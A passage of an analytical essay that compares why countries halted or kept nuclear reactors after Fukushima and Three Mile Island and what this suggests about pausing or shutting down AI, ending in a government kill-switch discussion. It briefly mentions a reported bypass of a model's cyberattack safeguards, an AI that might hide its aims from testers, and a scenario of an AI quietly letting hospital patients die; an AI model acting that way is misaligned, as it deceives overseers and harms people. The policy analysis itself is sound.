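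### The protest movement and the Green Party

Schreurs, a political scientist who sat on the 2011 Ethics Commission, traces the German exit largely to the anti-nuclear movement and the party that grew out of it, the Greens (*The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, 2014). In the 1970s, opponents of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in Baden-Württemberg, occupied the site, went to court and ran for office. They stopped the reactor after about ten years. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983. Three years later, fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany, and the Social Democrats, then the second-largest party, turned against nuclear power. By 1998 the two parties could form a government and negotiate an exit.

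The contrast with France and the United States supports her account. French protests in 2011 drew between 1,000 and 5,000 people each, and the main newspapers and broadcasters in both countries mostly ignored such protests. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. It suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when protests are intense, are in line with public opinion and have major political allies. Germany fits this hypothesis well, though the paper leaves it for others to test.

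The German movement was just as strong in the autumn of 2010, however, and it failed to stop the government from extending the reactors' lifetimes. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the extension, and 63% opposed it in a poll for the environment ministry. Uekoetter doubts that protest would have achieved much without growing doubts inside the nuclear industry.

This explanation fits Japan less well. Japan had no strong anti-nuclear party, yet it switched off far more reactors than Germany did. The biggest protests in Tokyo came in June 2012, after the last reactor had stopped.

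### An exit plan already written

When the accident happened, Germany already had a plan to phase out nuclear power, which it had only recently weakened. Skea and colleagues report that the reactors had 67 years of operation left between them under the 2002 law, and that the 2010 extension added 196. The extension gave seven reactors eight more years each and ten reactors 14 more years each. So about three-quarters of the fleet's remaining life in March 2011 had been granted less than six months earlier. Angela Merkel could revoke the extension much more easily than she could have cut short lifetimes that owners had counted on for decades.

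The American and French governments had no such plan and did not halt any reactors, which is consistent with a plan making a shutdown more likely. But Japan had no plan either, and its whole fleet still went offline for years, so a shutdown evidently doesn't require one.

### Elections

Votes held soon after the accident went against nuclear power in Germany and Italy. The German state of Baden-Württemberg held its election 16 days after the earthquake, and Italy held its referendum three months after it.

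Later election results were more favorable to nuclear power. François Hollande won the French presidency in May 2012 after promising to reduce nuclear power's share of electricity, but not to abandon it. In Japan's general election that December, candidates who wanted to abandon nuclear power did badly, and the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won by a landslide (Kim, 2017).

Hoffman and Durlak suggest that accidents have a shelf life. They lose their political force over time, faster in some countries than in others. The order of these four votes fits that idea, but the votes were about very different things. Italians were voting on reactors that did not exist, so rejecting them had no immediate drawback, while Japanese voters had many other reasons to punish the party in power.

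### Trust in the regulator

Japan's governors and mayors would not accept the regulator's word that a reactor was safe to restart, partly because the regulator had been discredited. Skea and colleagues think that in Britain, by contrast, a rapid review by an independent inspector helped prevent a decisive turn against nuclear power.

Germany doesn't fit this pattern. After Chernobyl, its government gave responsibility for nuclear safety to a new environment ministry, separate from the economics ministry that supported the industry. In 2011, the Reactor Safety Commission found German plants robust, but parliament closed them anyway. In the United States, the head of a large environmental group said that people had long seen the NRC as weak and too close to the industry, but no reactors were shut down as a result.

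Distrust therefore explains Japan's difficulty with restarts better than it explains which countries gave up nuclear power. A government can answer distrust by creating a better regulator, as Japan did. But if people believe the regulator is competent and still reject the risk, new safety rules are unlikely to satisfy them.

### Affordable substitutes

Polls suggest that Germans changed their minds more about whether they needed nuclear power than about whether they liked it. In 1991, 60% expected it to be a major source of energy in 30 years, but only 26% wanted it to be. By 2004, those shares had fallen to 26% and 19%. Skea and colleagues point out that the Ethics Commission also based its case mainly on the existence of less risky alternatives.

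Unlike Japan and Germany, France could not have halted its reactors in 2011, even if its government had wanted to. Nuclear power supplied three-quarters of its electricity, and no combination of neighbours and spare plants could have replaced that quickly. France was also earning more than 3 billion euros a year by exporting power.

The United States had plenty of coal and gas, and relied on reactors a little less than Germany did. It could have closed many of its reactors, but no government tried. Having a substitute makes a halt feasible, but governments still need a reason to order one.

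Japan shut down its reactors even though the substitutes were expensive, and that expense gave every later government a reason to restart them. Affordable substitutes therefore seem to matter more for whether a halt lasts than for whether it happens.

### Who owned the reactors, and who else depended on them

Only four companies owned Germany's reactors, which made it easier for the government to settle the terms of an exit. But France kept its reactors even though it had only one operator, the mostly state-owned Électricité de France. The most capable AI models also come from a small number of companies, which would make a halt easier to arrange. The French case suggests that this would not necessarily make a halt more likely, especially if the government had a stake in one of the companies.

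*Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2016) looks at the strength of the whole industry instead of the number of owners. It follows electricity in Germany and Japan from 1970 and finds that the two countries behaved much alike until about 1990. Demand then levelled off in Germany but kept rising in Japan. The two countries used similar amounts of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80% more than Germany.

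In the 1990s Germany connected no new reactors to the grid, while Japan built 15, and five more in the next decade. With no orders at home, the German companies that made nuclear equipment looked for other work. Siemens, which had helped build every German reactor, sold its reactor business in 2001 and was soon making wind turbines. That left the electricity companies to defend the reactors mostly on their own. In Japan, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi were still expanding abroad, and about 80,000 people worked in the nuclear industry in 2010.

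German nuclear power also had strong rivals. Coal had received more than 150 billion euros in subsidies since 1980 and had support among the Social Democrats, while wind power was growing fast and had the support of the Greens. When the two parties governed together, each had reasons to want the reactors closed. Cherp and colleagues call the resulting exit a huge win for coal. Japan had only about 600 coal-mining jobs left by 2007 and very little wind power, so its nuclear industry had no comparable rivals.

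Jewell (2017), who co-wrote the study, attributed the difference to "economy, geography, and the structure of energy systems" rather than stronger political will. This explanation is convincing for the 2002 law, but less so for 2011. The German nuclear industry was just as fragmented in autumn 2010, when it won its extension, and its structure can hardly have changed in the five months before the government changed its policy. The study also leaves out social movements and public opinion by design, so it cannot show that they mattered less than coal.

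### Closeness to the accident

Neither distance from Fukushima nor reactor design explains which countries shut down their reactors. Germany is about 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima, while China, which is much closer, kept its reactors running. If design had been decisive, the United States would have acted first, since it had 23 reactors of the same design as those at Fukushima.

Hoffman and Durlak argue that Germans felt close to Japan for historical reasons. German advisers helped to modernise Japan in the nineteenth century, the two countries were allies in the Second World War, and both rebuilt themselves as industrial exporters under occupation. The day after the earthquake, two leaders of the Greens said that even a high-tech country like Japan could not control nuclear power. But this argument would work just as well in France or the United States, which also admired Japanese engineering.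 Skea and colleagues mention cultural closeness but set it aside because it had played little part in the wider discussion.

The Ethics Commission considered a risk estimate that made a distant accident seem nearer. According to Schreurs, the estimate was that a given reactor has a Chernobyl-scale accident once in 10,000 years. With about 430 reactors in the world, that means one somewhere about every 23 years, close to the 25 years between Chernobyl and Fukushima. For Germany's 17 reactors alone, it means one in about 590 years, a much higher risk than the one Jarvis and colleagues cite. Two accidents are very little evidence for checking the estimate. Every government could have done the same arithmetic, so it cannot explain why Germany's was unusual.

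An accident at home does not guarantee a halt either. The United States did not shut down its reactor fleet after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### Why Japan kept its reactors and Germany gave them up

Japan had few of the conditions that favoured a nuclear exit in Germany. It had a strong nuclear industry, and it lacked an earlier exit plan, a powerful anti-nuclear party and a cheap substitute, but it still lost the use of every reactor. The best explanation is the inspection rule combined with the custom of local consent. An American reactor also stops to refuel, but its first licence lasts 40 years, and its owner doesn't need a governor's agreement to restart it. Under American rules, Japan might well have reviewed its reactors' safety while most of them kept running.

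Because the halt needed no general decision, Japan never had to choose between keeping nuclear power and giving it up. In 2012, Yoshihiko Noda's government tried to settle the question by offering the public three options for the share of the country's electricity that reactors would supply in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20–25%. In a government poll, almost half of respondents wanted to end nuclear power by 2030. The government also invited a sample of citizens to spend a weekend discussing the options, and their support for zero grew as they learned more.

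In September 2012, a council of ministers announced that Japan would aim to do without nuclear power in the 2030s. It would build no new reactors and close existing ones after 40 years, but would let them restart in the meantime if they passed strict safety checks. Skea and colleagues point out that the plan never became a full cabinet decision, which made it easy for the Liberal Democrats to abandon after their election win that December. Kim says the debate then shifted from whether to have reactors to how to make them safe.

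Japan also had more to lose from closing its reactors for good. If uranium counts as a domestic source, nuclear power made up three-quarters of the electricity Japan produced from domestic sources, and about half of Germany's. Nearly all the rest in Japan was hydropower, which had little room to grow, while Germany could dig more coal and trade electricity with its neighbours. By the 1990s the Japanese government was also spending between 120 and 180 billion yen a year to support new plants, and most of that money went to the host towns. Some people suspect a military motive as well, since a country with a nuclear industry could build a bomb more quickly. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister, made that case openly in 2011, but it was never official policy.

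Giving up the option to restart its reactors allowed Germany to offer investors more certainty. Anyone thinking of building a wind farm or a gas plant had to guess whether the reactors would really close, and the 2010 extension had just shown that the dates could move. Once all the main parties supported the exit, the electricity companies could no longer hope that the next election would save their reactors. Keeping idle reactors available for restart would have left investors in doubt. But giving up that option also meant that Germany had no idle reactors to fall back on when gas became scarce in 2022.

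### How much so few cases can prove

If each of the seven conditions is either present or absent, there are 128 combinations, but the first table has only seven countries. Germany had nearly all of the conditions at once, so its case alone cannot show which mattered.

With so few countries, it is easy to find a pattern that fits every case but means little. For example, the United States, France and Britain have nuclear weapons and kept their reactors running, while the other four countries in the table have no nuclear weapons and either halted reactors or ruled out new ones. Skea and colleagues suggest that Britain's nuclear weapons are connected with its calm about nuclear risks. But Finland, which has no nuclear weapons, kept building a new reactor after the accident.

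The ratings are also open to hindsight bias, because researchers already knew what each country had done when they rated the strength of its anti-nuclear movement and the availability of alternatives. Someone who knows that Germany closed its reactors will probably rate its movement as strong.

Comparing Germany with itself at different times is more informative, because much about the country stayed the same.

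| Year | Recent major accident | Exit plan in place | Governing parties | Decision on existing reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Yes (Chernobyl) | No | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | West German reactors kept running |
| 2000 | No | No | Social Democrats and Greens | Exit by the early 2020s |
| 2010 | No | Yes | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Exit postponed |
| 2011 | Yes (Fukushima) | Yes | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Eight closed at once, the rest by 2022 |

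The same parties governed Germany in 1986, 2010 and 2011. They kept the reactors in 1986, after an accident but with no exit plan, and in 2010, with a plan but no recent accident. They closed them only in 2011, when they had both. This suggests that a government that likes a technology needs both a shock and an exit plan before it will give the technology up, while a government that already dislikes it needs only the plan.

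These are only four decisions in one country, and other things changed between them. Most West German reactors were fairly new in 1986, and their owners had not yet earned back the cost of building them. By 2011 the oldest had run for more than 30 years and had largely paid for themselves, so closing them was cheaper with or without a written plan.

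## What writers on AI have concluded from nuclear accidents

Writers on AI often use nuclear accidents to predict what governments would do after an AI disaster. Many start from Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident in the United States, and mention Fukushima only in passing. Some expect an accident to stop AI development, and either hope for or dread that outcome. Others doubt that an accident would have much effect.

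### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but the accident did very little measurable harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Don’t let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power* (2020) puts the average radiation dose to the 2 million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

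The public reaction was much larger. Support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, though some of the fall may have come before the accident. Americans were still evenly split in 2019. Bad luck and bad communication probably made the reaction worse. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened two weeks before the accident. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) recounts that the regulator also issued an evacuation order because of false information about the radiation, then withdrew it.

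*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) argues that the boom in American reactor construction was over before the accident. The last order came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that about 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Many accounts nevertheless blame the accident for ending construction, since no new project started for about 30 years.

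Koomey and Hultman put most of the blame on economics. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but growth slowed to around 3% after the oil shocks. Over ten years, 7% growth almost doubles demand, while 3% growth raises it by only about a third, which left many of the reactors on order without customers for their power. Utilities usually aim for a reserve margin of 15–20%, but the national figure reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% soon after the accident, a serious problem for an industry that borrows heavily to build.

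The two researchers accept that new safety rules after the accident delayed some unfinished reactors and raised their cost. They doubt that anyone can measure exactly how much each cause mattered. Their case is strong for the 1970s, because the accident could not have caused cancellations that came before it, but weaker for later decades, when interest rates had fallen and fear of another accident may still have discouraged new orders.

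The United States kept its other reactors running after the accident at Three Mile Island. Even the plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, according to *Physics Today*. Its owner is now preparing to restart it again, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy*. The accident is therefore much better evidence about whether people will keep building a technology after a scare than about whether they will switch off what they already use.

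### Would a disaster bring a crackdown on AI?

The most direct use of Three Mile Island in the AI debate is in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author lc. It responds to people who expect governments to do little after an AI disaster because COVID-19 killed millions but led to little serious work on preventing pandemics.

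lc thinks this comparison misses the importance of blame. A pandemic looks like a natural event, while a reactor or an AI system belongs to a company that voters and journalists can punish. Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet lc says it let activists get nuclear power regulated until new plants made no economic sense. If the media could pin millions of deaths on a big technology company's AI laboratory, lc would expect "a near shutdown of AI research". lc does not think such an accident is likely, because an AI able to cause it could probably kill everyone.

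In the replies, Rob Bensinger thought the title too confident, since a disaster might speed up AI as easily as slow it down. He also doubted that one could turn a civilisation that was badly failing at AI safety into one that handled it well. Another commenter worried that legislators would write rules that made sense to them but accidentally outlawed useful safety work.

A disagreement about the hardware that dangerous AI would need matters more for the nuclear comparison. If anyone could build it on an old laptop, a ban would work about as poorly as past attempts to ban strong encryption. If it needs specialised chips that only very large companies can afford, governments could restrict it much as they restrict reactors. When another commenter asked what a crackdown would look like, lc suggested a range from the approvals drug companies need to the hurdles a nuclear fusion start-up would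 face.

The nuclear record supports lc on public opinion. Three Mile Island had almost no victims but still turned many Americans against nuclear power, and it was much easier to blame on someone than a virus is. But lc overstates the accident's effect on what happened next. In 1979 American utilities had too many power plants and faced very expensive loans, so many were glad to drop a reactor. AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, with fast-growing demand and investors eager to pay for more data centres. To halt AI, an accident would have to overcome that pressure, whereas Three Mile Island mostly pushed the nuclear industry in the direction it was already going.

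Even if lc is right about the cause, the United States stopped adding new reactors, which corresponds to a pause in AI development rather than a halt.

### Backlash as the thing to prevent

Other writers also expect a crackdown but want to avoid it. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, lead to burdensome regulation and let China overtake the United States. It recommends that the government keep its AI Safety Institute, which was then facing cuts, and set up a central system for reporting AI incidents. It also recommends that officials and companies agree in advance on who does what in a crisis.

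CNAS supports the warning by linking Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. It also says countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. Both figures probably come from *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2011), a statistical study of 123 countries from 1965 to 2000, which concluded that major accidents make a country substantially less likely to build reactors.

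A fall in that probability is different from a fall in the number of reactors. Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form it is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bA* + controls,

where *p* is the chance that a country starts building, and *A* changes from 0 to 1 when the accident happens. If a country had a 10% chance of starting in a given year, a 72% fall would leave it with a chance of 2.8%. But the model treats a country that starts six reactors the same as one that starts a single reactor, so it cannot say that construction fell by 72%.

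The number of new projects doesn't fit such a sudden collapse very well. The world began building an average of about 19 reactors a year from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. A 72% fall would have left about five a year, but construction starts did not settle in the low single digits until the 1990s. By then Chernobyl had happened too, and reactors had become much more expensive.

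The variable *A* also picks up any other change around 1979 that the controls miss. Csereklyei tried to address this by studying the capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, controlling for each country's energy use. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. She also notes that construction starts worldwide had already fallen sharply from 1977.

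Her study is not conclusive either. She counted reactors under construction, and each one stays in that count for years, so her measure would be slow to show a drop in new projects after 1979. She also found no significant effect of real interest rates, which counts against part of Koomey and Hultman's explanation, although an average across 31 countries could hide an effect in the United States. Overall, the evidence that Chernobyl reduced construction is fairly good, but the 72% figure for Three Mile Island deserves little weight.

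CNAS also treats Fukushima as another case of backlash, and says Germany's closures increased its dependence on Russian fossil fuels. That effect was small, since the phase-out added less than 2% to German gas use before the last few closures. Reactor construction continued worldwide after Fukushima. Schneider and Froggatt, in *The Global Decline of Nuclear Energy*, counted 66 reactors under construction about two years after the accident, and the World Nuclear Association now counts 70. Almost half the capacity under construction is in China. China's share is consistent with Fuhrmann's finding that accidents have more influence in democracies, and it gives some support to CNAS's fear that an accident would slow the United States more than China.

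Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares the danger to the 1937 fire that destroyed the airship *Hindenburg*. He told The Guardian, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that the airship "was a dead technology" after the fire. But airship passengers could still cross the Atlantic by ship, and aeroplanes were about to replace both, so the airship's fate is weak evidence about what would happen to a technology with no good substitute.

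Preventing accidents is sensible even if CNAS has the history wrong, and people who want AI restricted have no reason to object. Their disagreement with CNAS is over whether the rules that follow an accident are excessive. Koomey and Hultman argue that some of the stricter regulation after Three Mile Island was justified, because the reactors had not been as safe as the industry claimed. In that case, part of what CNAS calls backlash was necessary to make the technology safe.

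### Whether a temporary stop would end

Opponents of an AI pause have also cited Germany's three-month moratorium as a warning that a short stop can become permanent. They admit that some moratoriums end quickly, as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research did after 1974. Others lead to legal bans, as the 1958 moratorium on atmospheric nuclear tests did with a 1963 treaty.

These writers expect an AI pause to become difficult to lift because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its aims from the people testing it. They also worry that if companies kept building better chips during a pause, they could train far more capable models as soon as it ended. Governments, foreseeing that jump, might keep extending the pause to avoid it.

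Germany alone is a poor basis for a general rule. Other nuclear stops ended in several different ways:

| Stop | How long it was supposed to last | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, 1979 | Until the regulator allowed a restart | Restarted in 1985 |
| Sweden's decision to give up nuclear power, 1980 | For good, with the last closure by 2010 | Sweden still runs reactors |
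| Finland's halt to new construction after Chernobyl | No fixed date | Finland began building again in 2005 |
| China's suspension of approvals, 2011 | No fixed date | China leads the world in reactor construction |
| Germany's moratorium on its oldest reactors, 2011 | Three months | None of them ran again |
| Japan's idling of its reactors, from 2011 | No fixed date | 15 of 54 had restarted by October 2026 |

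Germany's shutdown is the only one in the table that officials announced as a short pause and then made permanent. They could build on an earlier law to phase out nuclear power, and an AI moratorium would have no equivalent.

Sweden's experience is almost the reverse of Germany's. Its promise to end nuclear power for good, with the date 30 years away, proved easier to abandon than Germany's three-month order. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Yet the government also let new plants load fuel and allowed further construction, which, as Csereklyei points out, cast doubt on its commitment. It did not speed up the exit after Chernobyl either.

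Japan is a much better example for people who fear an endless pause, because restarts there depended on approvals that the government could not hurry. An AI pause that lasted until developers could prove their systems safe would work similarly, and AI developers would know less than an electricity company does about what counts as proof. A pause with a fixed end date is less likely to become endless, because legislators would have to vote to extend it, but it also gives less protection, since the systems might be no safer when it ends.

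The same opponents argue that a long AI pause would be nearly impossible to enforce. As chips and training methods improve, dangerous models would become cheap enough for small groups to train in secret, and stopping them might take something close to a global police state. This argument is in tension with the fear that the pause would last forever, though a ban could remain in law while people evaded it. Nuclear history offers little guidance on enforcement, because power reactors have never become cheap or compact enough for small groups to build in secret.

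### Why some writers advise against waiting

Some people in AI safety think it is callous to hope for a warning shot and a mistake to rely on one. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument most fully.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI much smarter than people would not make a clumsy first attempt that gave anyone time to react. Any accident that people survived would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and its makers could draw a lesson from the accident that suited them. If a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, for instance, the companies might say they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

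Some writers on AI also doubt that AI developers would learn much from a near miss. After a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires, a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. When a chatbot misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

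An AI accident might also be hard to recognise as one. Opponents of waiting describe a scenario in which an AI quietly lets intensive-care patients die in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers offer whatever explanation suits their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds.

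The nuclear comparison is least reassuring when it comes to identifying the cause of an accident. At Fukushima it was clear that the radiation came from the reactors, and television cameras had filmed the buildings exploding. The cause of an AI accident could be much more ambiguous, so the political reaction to nuclear accidents probably shows what happens when responsibility is unusually clear.

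The claim that people react badly to warnings has mixed support. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, lists events that activists used to press for new rules on various technologies. It rates the harm each event did and how relevant it was to the activists' cause. Some of the entries are:

| Event | Harm | Relevance to the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
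| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Reinforced safety rules that were already tightening |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Catastrophic near the plant | High | European opinion turned against nuclear power, and Italy closed its plants |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Significant across the region | Low | More opposition to genetically modified crops, followed by bans |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997 | None | Low | The same |
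| Suspected laboratory origin of COVID-19 | Significant worldwide | Unclear | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

The harm an event did is a poor guide to how governments responded. Dolly the cloned sheep hurt nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, but she helped to turn Europeans against them. Covid-19, which some suspect began with a laboratory leak, killed millions, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous has largely continued. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement uses the pandemic case to argue that even a terrible shock can change very little.

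The list has its own bias, since people remember events that activists managed to use and forget most others. AI Impacts also warns that it checked some entries less carefully than others. Still, Three Mile Island and Dolly show that a small event can have a large political effect. Anyone who says that an AI accident would have no political effect has to explain why it would resemble COVID-19 more than those two events.

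Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government had prepared for one. They compare this to the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. lc also expected a response like the one to September 11, with new security agencies and "a war in the wrong country".

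Germany already had a law for phasing out nuclear power, which supports the advice to prepare. Japan stopped its reactors without a plan, but it had the inspection rule, which has no equivalent for AI. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that accidents short of catastrophe now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that very few people are working on what to do after one. Preparing seems a reasonable response to the evidence, and people can do it without hoping for an accident.

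### Whether stopping gets harder as reliance grows

Some people want to wait to pause AI until it is about as capable as a skilled person, so that it can help with safety research. Dickens (2026) argued in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that AI would be harder to stop by then. AI that can do most jobs would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would lobby hard against a pause. If it can speed up safety research, it can also speed up the development of more capable AI, perhaps even by individuals working at home. It might also change society so much that plans made now would no longer work.

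Others add that stopping AI would take time even after a government decided to do it, because the United States and China would probably have to agree first and then persuade everyone else. Meanwhile, AI would keep spreading through the economy. Germany already had a written plan and had no foreign government to persuade. It passed its phase-out law less than five months after Fukushima, but then took almost twelve years to close its last reactor.

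The argument that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880 rests on a similar premise, that the case for a pause will weaken as AI accounts for more of the world's economic growth. If both sides are right that a pause costs more the later it happens, they disagree mainly about whether AI is dangerous enough to justify an early one.

The record on reactors partly supports the idea that reliance makes stopping harder. France relied on its reactors too heavily to switch them off in 2011. Fuhrmann found that accidents discourage construction most in countries that have not yet invested in nuclear energy, and Csereklyei found that countries already building reactors tended to keep building. But the pattern doesn't hold at lower levels of reliance. Japan depended on reactors more than the United States did, yet Japan shut its reactors down and the United States did not. So reliance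 may matter less than other conditions until it is very high, and nobody knows how high that would be for AI.

A pause in development would also take effect slowly. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, but they finished many they had already begun, and completions picked up again in the mid-1980s. Businesses would likewise keep finding new uses for existing models long after developers stopped training better ones. The economy would therefore lose growth gradually, which might make a pause easier to accept.

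As a counterargument to his own case, Dickens suggests that AI may become so unpopular by taking people's jobs that a pause gets easier. The nearest parallel is Germany's coal industry, which competed with nuclear power and gained from the first exit law. People replaced by AI could likewise become a large group with a direct interest in stopping it.

The coal industry, however, still had its mines and power stations when the reactors closed, so it could immediately replace some of their electricity. Workers who lost their jobs to AI several years before a halt may have moved away, retired or forgotten how to do the work. Even if many of them voted for the halt, they might be unable to replace the AI systems.

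## Whether AI in daily use could be switched off as reactors were

In June 2026 the US government made an AI company switch off two models that people were already using. The company did so within hours, and both models were back in less than three weeks. The shutdown is good evidence that a government can stop an AI model quickly, but weak evidence that an economy could manage without AI, because other models kept running.

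### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general sale with extra safeguards, while only selected customers could use Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

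The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaw narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software bugs. Prime Minister Kan had no power to order a shutdown at Hamaoka, but he got one by asking. If Sacks is right, a request did not work with Anthropic, and the government had to issue an order.

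The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs an export licence for a particular item. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the export rules cover this case. Someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer but not the weights, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is probably that access might still give away the technology through "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of answers from a better one.

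A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later. Germany's moratorium also relied on a strained reading of an existing law, and a court took almost two years to rule against it. In both cases the companies stopped first and the legal argument came later, so a doubtful legal basis does little to prevent a short halt.

### Permission that does not run out

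Japan's reactors went offline because their permission to run lapsed at every periodic inspection. No American, European or British law makes permission to run a general-purpose AI model lapse in this way. After releasing a model, a developer can keep running it until the developer chooses to stop or is ordered to.

The closest rule is probably Article 44 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Some "high-risk" systems, such as certain medical devices, need a certificate from an independent inspector, which lasts at most four or five years. If inspectors stopped renewing certificates, these systems would go out of use one by one, as the reactors did, but far more slowly. With expiry dates spread evenly, 75–80% of the certificates would still be valid after a year, whereas Japan lost 93% of its running reactors in that time. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from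 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Japan's inspection rule applied to reactors that were already running. A law that required approval for every new AI model would not have the same effect, because customers would keep using the present model if the regulator refused to approve the next one.

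Legislators could copy the Japanese rule by licensing each large model for a year at a time. AI companies and many of their customers would presumably fight this hard, because an official could then shut down a service by not renewing the model's license.

### Powers to withdraw a model

Unless permission to operate lapses, someone has to order a halt. A government can at least stop using a model itself. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The institute also criticised the June order for having no published criteria.

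Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", which could affect everyone who uses the model. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is higher.

The fine may be too small to make a company withdraw its model. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe could lose up to 20% of its turnover by withdrawing its main model there for a year, compared with a fine of 3%. It might still comply to protect its reputation or avoid further penalties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talking to companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Christoph regards withdrawal as the most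 extreme of the office's powers and thinks the office has too few staff for its job.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power designed for emergencies. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let the government make regulations under which a minister could shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

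- Something had compromised an important computer network.
- An AI system had caused this or contributed to it.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the owner could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. They could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. This condition could make a halt much longer than its supporters intend, as similar conditions did in Japan.

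The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. Its reason was that a model blocked in Britain would probably remain available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. In October the government proposed a milder amendment of its own, meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

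The United States has no law written for this purpose. Anthropic has said it wants one, and in June it published a proposed framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under it, the government could block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company was circulating in Congress. The bill's test was much stricter, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

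Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing a bill that Semafor described in September as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing the news site Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The department had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, which makes the objection understandable.

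| Power | Status in late 2026 | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
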